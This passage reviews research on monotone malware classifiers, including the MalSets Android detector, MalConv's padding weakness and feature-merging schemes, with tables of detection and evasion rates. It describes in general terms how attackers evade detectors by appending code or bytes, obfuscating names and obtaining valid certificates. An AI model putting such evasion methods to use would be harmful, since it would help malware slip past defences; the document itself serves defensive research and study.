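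- Separate features for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, became one feature for using any packer, because an attacker can easily switch packers.
- A trusted company's signature became a feature that is 1 when the signature is missing.

This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. They trained on older scans and tested on newer ones at five dates between 2013 and 2014. The ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. The monotone one detected 61.9%, about 13 percentage points less, with a false alarm rate of 1.0%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the monotone constraint from that of the dropped features.

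Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either a monotone classifier or an ordinary one flagged it. In one test, the combination caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker who could only add features could not evade it, though she might still evade detection with the other 17%. Microsoft has run monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus since late 2018, and reported that, on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them was blocking malware that its other models missed.

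### MalSets: keeping the strongest evidence

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android malware detector designed to reduce this drawback. Its input is the set of text strings that the DREBIN extractor finds in an app, such as the names of permissions and system calls.

An ordinary neural network gives each feature a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Each position in the total is called a channel. Suppose one channel measures evidence of malware, a malicious feature contributes 3 to it, and each harmless feature contributes −1. The channel's total falls from 3 to 0 when the attacker adds three harmless features. The malicious feature is still in the app, but its effect on this channel no longer reaches the later parts of the network.

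MalSets takes the maximum in each channel instead. The maximum of 3, −1, −1 and −1 is still 3. If S is the app's original set of features and o is the set the attacker adds, then channel j becomes

rⱼ(S ∪ o) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(o)) ≥ rⱼ(S).

Additions can therefore only raise a channel or leave it unchanged. They could still lower the score, because the final stage might treat some channels as evidence that the app is harmless. Suppose the score is 2r₁ − 3r₂ and the channels start at (3, 0), for a score of 6. An added feature with the values (0, 3) changes the channels to (3, 3) and the score to −3. MalSets prevents this by not allowing negative weights in the final stage, so raising a channel can never lower the score.

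The part of the network that computes each string's numbers doesn't need to be monotone, because it processes each string separately, so adding a string can't change the numbers of those already there. A sum would also be safe if no contribution were negative and the final stage were monotone, but taking the maximum also prevents many weak signals from adding up to a strong one.

MalSets also uses every string in an app. Most DREBIN-based detectors use a fixed list chosen during training, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. MalSets passes each string through a general text-embedding model, which also works on new strings. Using every string helps because a monotone detector can't catch a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that contains all of its features. Herzog and colleagues count at least one such harmless app for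 32% of malware when the detector uses a list of 10,000 features, and for 3% when it uses all strings.

### How MalSets performed

The dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of them malware. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2021. They then updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps with the least certain predictions, and measured results over the last 30 months.

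Each of the five attacks could add at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. They ranged from choosing the pieces at random to the white-box attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. For each detector, the table shows the F1 score out of 100 without an attack, and the share of the malware it had detected that evaded it under two of the attacks.

| Features used | How the network combines them | Final stage | F1, no attack | Evaded, random | Evaded, white-box |
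|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Sum | Unrestricted | 37.5 | 49.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Sum | Monotone output layer only | 17.5 | 51.3% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Sum, no negative weights anywhere | Monotone | 13.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | Maximum | Unrestricted | 45.7 | 48.5% | 99.5% |
| All strings | Maximum | Unrestricted | 48.1 | 46.9% | 96.5% |
| All strings | Sum of non-negative values | Monotone | 36.3 | 0% | 0% |
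| All strings | Maximum (MalSets) | Monotone | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that a monotone output layer can't restore evidence that the sum has cancelled. The fourth and fifth show that the maximum alone hardly slows a white-box attacker. The zeros follow from the proof, so they confirm the code works as designed but don't test the theory.

MalSets kept its F1 of 38.4 under all five attacks, while the white-box attack reduced the best unrestricted detector's F1 from 48.1 to 2.3. The strongest earlier monotone method scored only 23.9 without an attack. MalSets' F1 is still low, and it is about a fifth lower than the same design achieves without the monotone final stage.

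The choice is less clear if the defender can learn from attacked apps. When Herzog and colleagues included such apps in the monthly updates, the unrestricted version recovered to an F1 of 36.7. Its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. A defender who gets labels quickly and faces few attacks might reasonably prefer the unrestricted version.

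The experiment used a record of how each piece of code changes the features and didn't rebuild the apps. It therefore assumed that adding code leaves all the original strings in place. If the tools that rebuild an app drop or rename some strings, the proof doesn't cover the rebuilt app.

### When an addition lowers a feature

Fleshman and colleagues found a similar gap in MalConv, the Windows detector that reads raw bytes. Appending an unused section to a program got 95.4% of malware past the ordinary model. They expected none to get past a version with non-negative weights, but 0.6% did. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a padding symbol, and the model had learned to count padding as slight evidence of malware, probably because malware files in the training data tended to be smaller. Adding bytes to the file therefore removed some of that evidence by replacing padding. Random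 bytes worked as well as chosen ones.

They suggested preventing the model from using the padding symbol, but that may not be enough. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), appending bytes also evaded the non-negative MalConv in other studies. The paper attributes this to the layer that converts each byte into a list of numbers, because non-negative weights in that layer don't make the whole model monotone.

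Gimenez and colleagues compared two feature sets by running eight attacks on 200 Windows programs detected as malicious. One set had 40 features they had chosen to be hard for an attacker to lower. The other was EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes histograms. The table gives the share of programs that no attack got past the detector, and the AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

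| Model | AUC, 40 features | Not evaded, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Not evaded, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With the EMBER features, attacks evaded the monotone models slightly more often than the ordinary ones. With the 40 features, the ordinary models resisted nearly every attack and detected malware much better. The choice of features therefore explains most of the measured resistance. However, the attacks had only 60 seconds per file, and an ordinary model is not guaranteed to resist a longer attack.

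### Deleting, renaming and obfuscating

The assumption that attackers only add features is often false. Most of EvadeML's evasive variants against Hidost did more than add features. Scano and colleagues report that their Android attack can also obfuscate system calls, app components, permissions and web addresses in working malware. If a detector uses names as features, disguising a name removes one feature and may add another.

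Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible but leave them out of scope. Later in the paper, they call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Scano and colleagues, which they cite. Taking the maximum may even make MalSets more sensitive to removals, because at most 200 strings, one per channel, determine its score. If an attacker disguises one of them, the next strongest string takes its place, and it may be much weaker.

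Defending only against additions can also leave a model weaker against other changes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares monotone models with neural networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions. The monotone models had the best proven accuracy against insertions on 3,461 malicious PDFs, but the networks were more robust against attackers who could make any change.

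Merging features can handle some renaming. If an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, the count of each call may fall, but their sum stays the same. Incer and colleagues used this idea for packers and for two ways of loading the same library. Gimenez and colleagues automated it in the detector ERDALT. It learns from example attacks which combinations of features never fall, then passes those combinations to a monotone network. On EMBER, the share of programs that no attack got past the detector rose from 82% to 96%, and the AUC rose slightly to 93.0%. The guarantee holds only if the defender knows every change to the features that a transformation can cause. Ordinary hardening on the same attack examples gave similar resistance and, with some models, better detection.

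Attackers can also get around features that seem impossible to fake. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors can't get a signature from a trusted company, and they checked by hand which companies to trust. Microsoft describes malware with valid certificates, including the LockerGoga ransomware, and says attackers often obtain them by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

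The assumption is safer for a record that can only grow. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone networks to the log of what a program does as it runs. New lines can't lower the score, so following a suspicious action with harmless ones doesn't make the program look safer. The program's author can still look for a way to do the same damage without that action.
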